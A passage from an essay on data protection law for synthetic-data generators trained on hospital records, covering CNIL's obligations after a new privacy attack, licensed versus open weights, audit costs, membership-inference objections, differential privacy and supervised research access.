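Suppose the drug company has had the generator for a year when a new attack recovers the woman's diagnosis. According to CNIL, a provider that wrongly considered its model anonymous should prevent people from exploiting the weakness and find out whether anyone already has. If there has been a data breach, the provider must document it, notify CNIL within 72 hours if people are likely to be at risk, and inform those people if the risk is high. CNIL may require the provider to retrain the model or withdraw it.

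The hospital can warn the right patients only if it knows whose records it used. If it had deleted the list of the 10,000 patients whose records trained the model, it would have to write to all 20,000, and half of those letters would alarm people needlessly.

CNIL doesn't assume that the provider is at fault. A provider that tested its model properly, documented the work and responded well may escape liability if an unforeseeable advance made the extraction possible. This gives providers a good reason to pay for an audit. The date of each test also matters, because a hospital could hardly call an attack unforeseeable if researchers had published it before the release.

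For licensed weights, the most practical remedy is a contract that requires the drug company to delete the generator, every copy and any model it has built from them. The hospital has to negotiate this before delivery. The hospital could also start by letting the company query the generator over the internet, because it can shut off that access, and hand over the weights only after a year and another test.

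Open weights are much harder to deal with because anyone may have downloaded them, fine-tuned them or merged them with other models, and published the result. CNIL's *AI* (2026) notes that one model can have numerous descendants, and CNIL offers a tool called Genmod for exploring the family trees of open-weight models. A regulator could use such a tree to find the people to contact. The tree wouldn't show whether the woman's record had survived the later training, but the hospital could test for its canaries in each descendant. It is still unsettled how much the law can demand of people who merely hold a copy. CNIL plans to issue recommendations on models that aren't anonymous, including open-source ones, and to consult the public on them.

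### Objections to stricter proof

Small firms would find the strongest audits very expensive. Suppose the computing to train a generator costs $50. An audit that trains two more generators would cost $100, and one that trains 100 would cost $5,000. The most demanding attacks on synthetic tables use 1,200 training runs, which would cost $60,000 for each setting. PANAME should reduce the programming work, as intended, but someone still has to pay for the computing. A regulator could accept the cheaper audits for small releases and require the strongest only when a company publishes data on many people or gives away the model's weights.

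Zhao and colleagues also have a good answer to the complaint about cost. In their view, people may use synthetic data without an audit to reduce exposure, as long as they don't present it as proof of privacy. In legal terms, a clinic that can't afford to test its table could still share it as personal data, with a contract, security measures and a legal basis. It would have to test the table only if it wanted the data treated as anonymous and therefore outside data protection law.

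Some companies object that many membership attacks assume too much, since the attacker must know the training algorithm and have a large set of similar records, which the neighbour doesn't have. This is a fair objection to calling data personal because one such attack worked, but a strong attack is still the best way to find out whether the generator depends on individual records. The hospital can run one for that purpose and then argue, under the European approach, that in context nobody likely to obtain the table could do the same. That argument works for the neighbour but is much weaker for the drug company, which employs people who could train the shadow models.

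Test results also become outdated as attacks improve, so a certificate from 2026 may mean little in 2030. Differential privacy is the only evidence here that doesn't weaken in this way, provided that the software implements it correctly. Any other evidence needs a margin of safety and a scheduled retest.

Researchers will object that strict proof would deprive them of useful data, and for rare conditions they are right. A generator that passes a test for every individual will hardly ever produce records of the woman's disorder, which are what a specialist in it wants to see. A better arrangement might follow the Czech system, in which staff run researchers' finished analysis on the real database. The hospital could publish a tested table for diabetes research and let specialists apply to have her record analysed under supervision.
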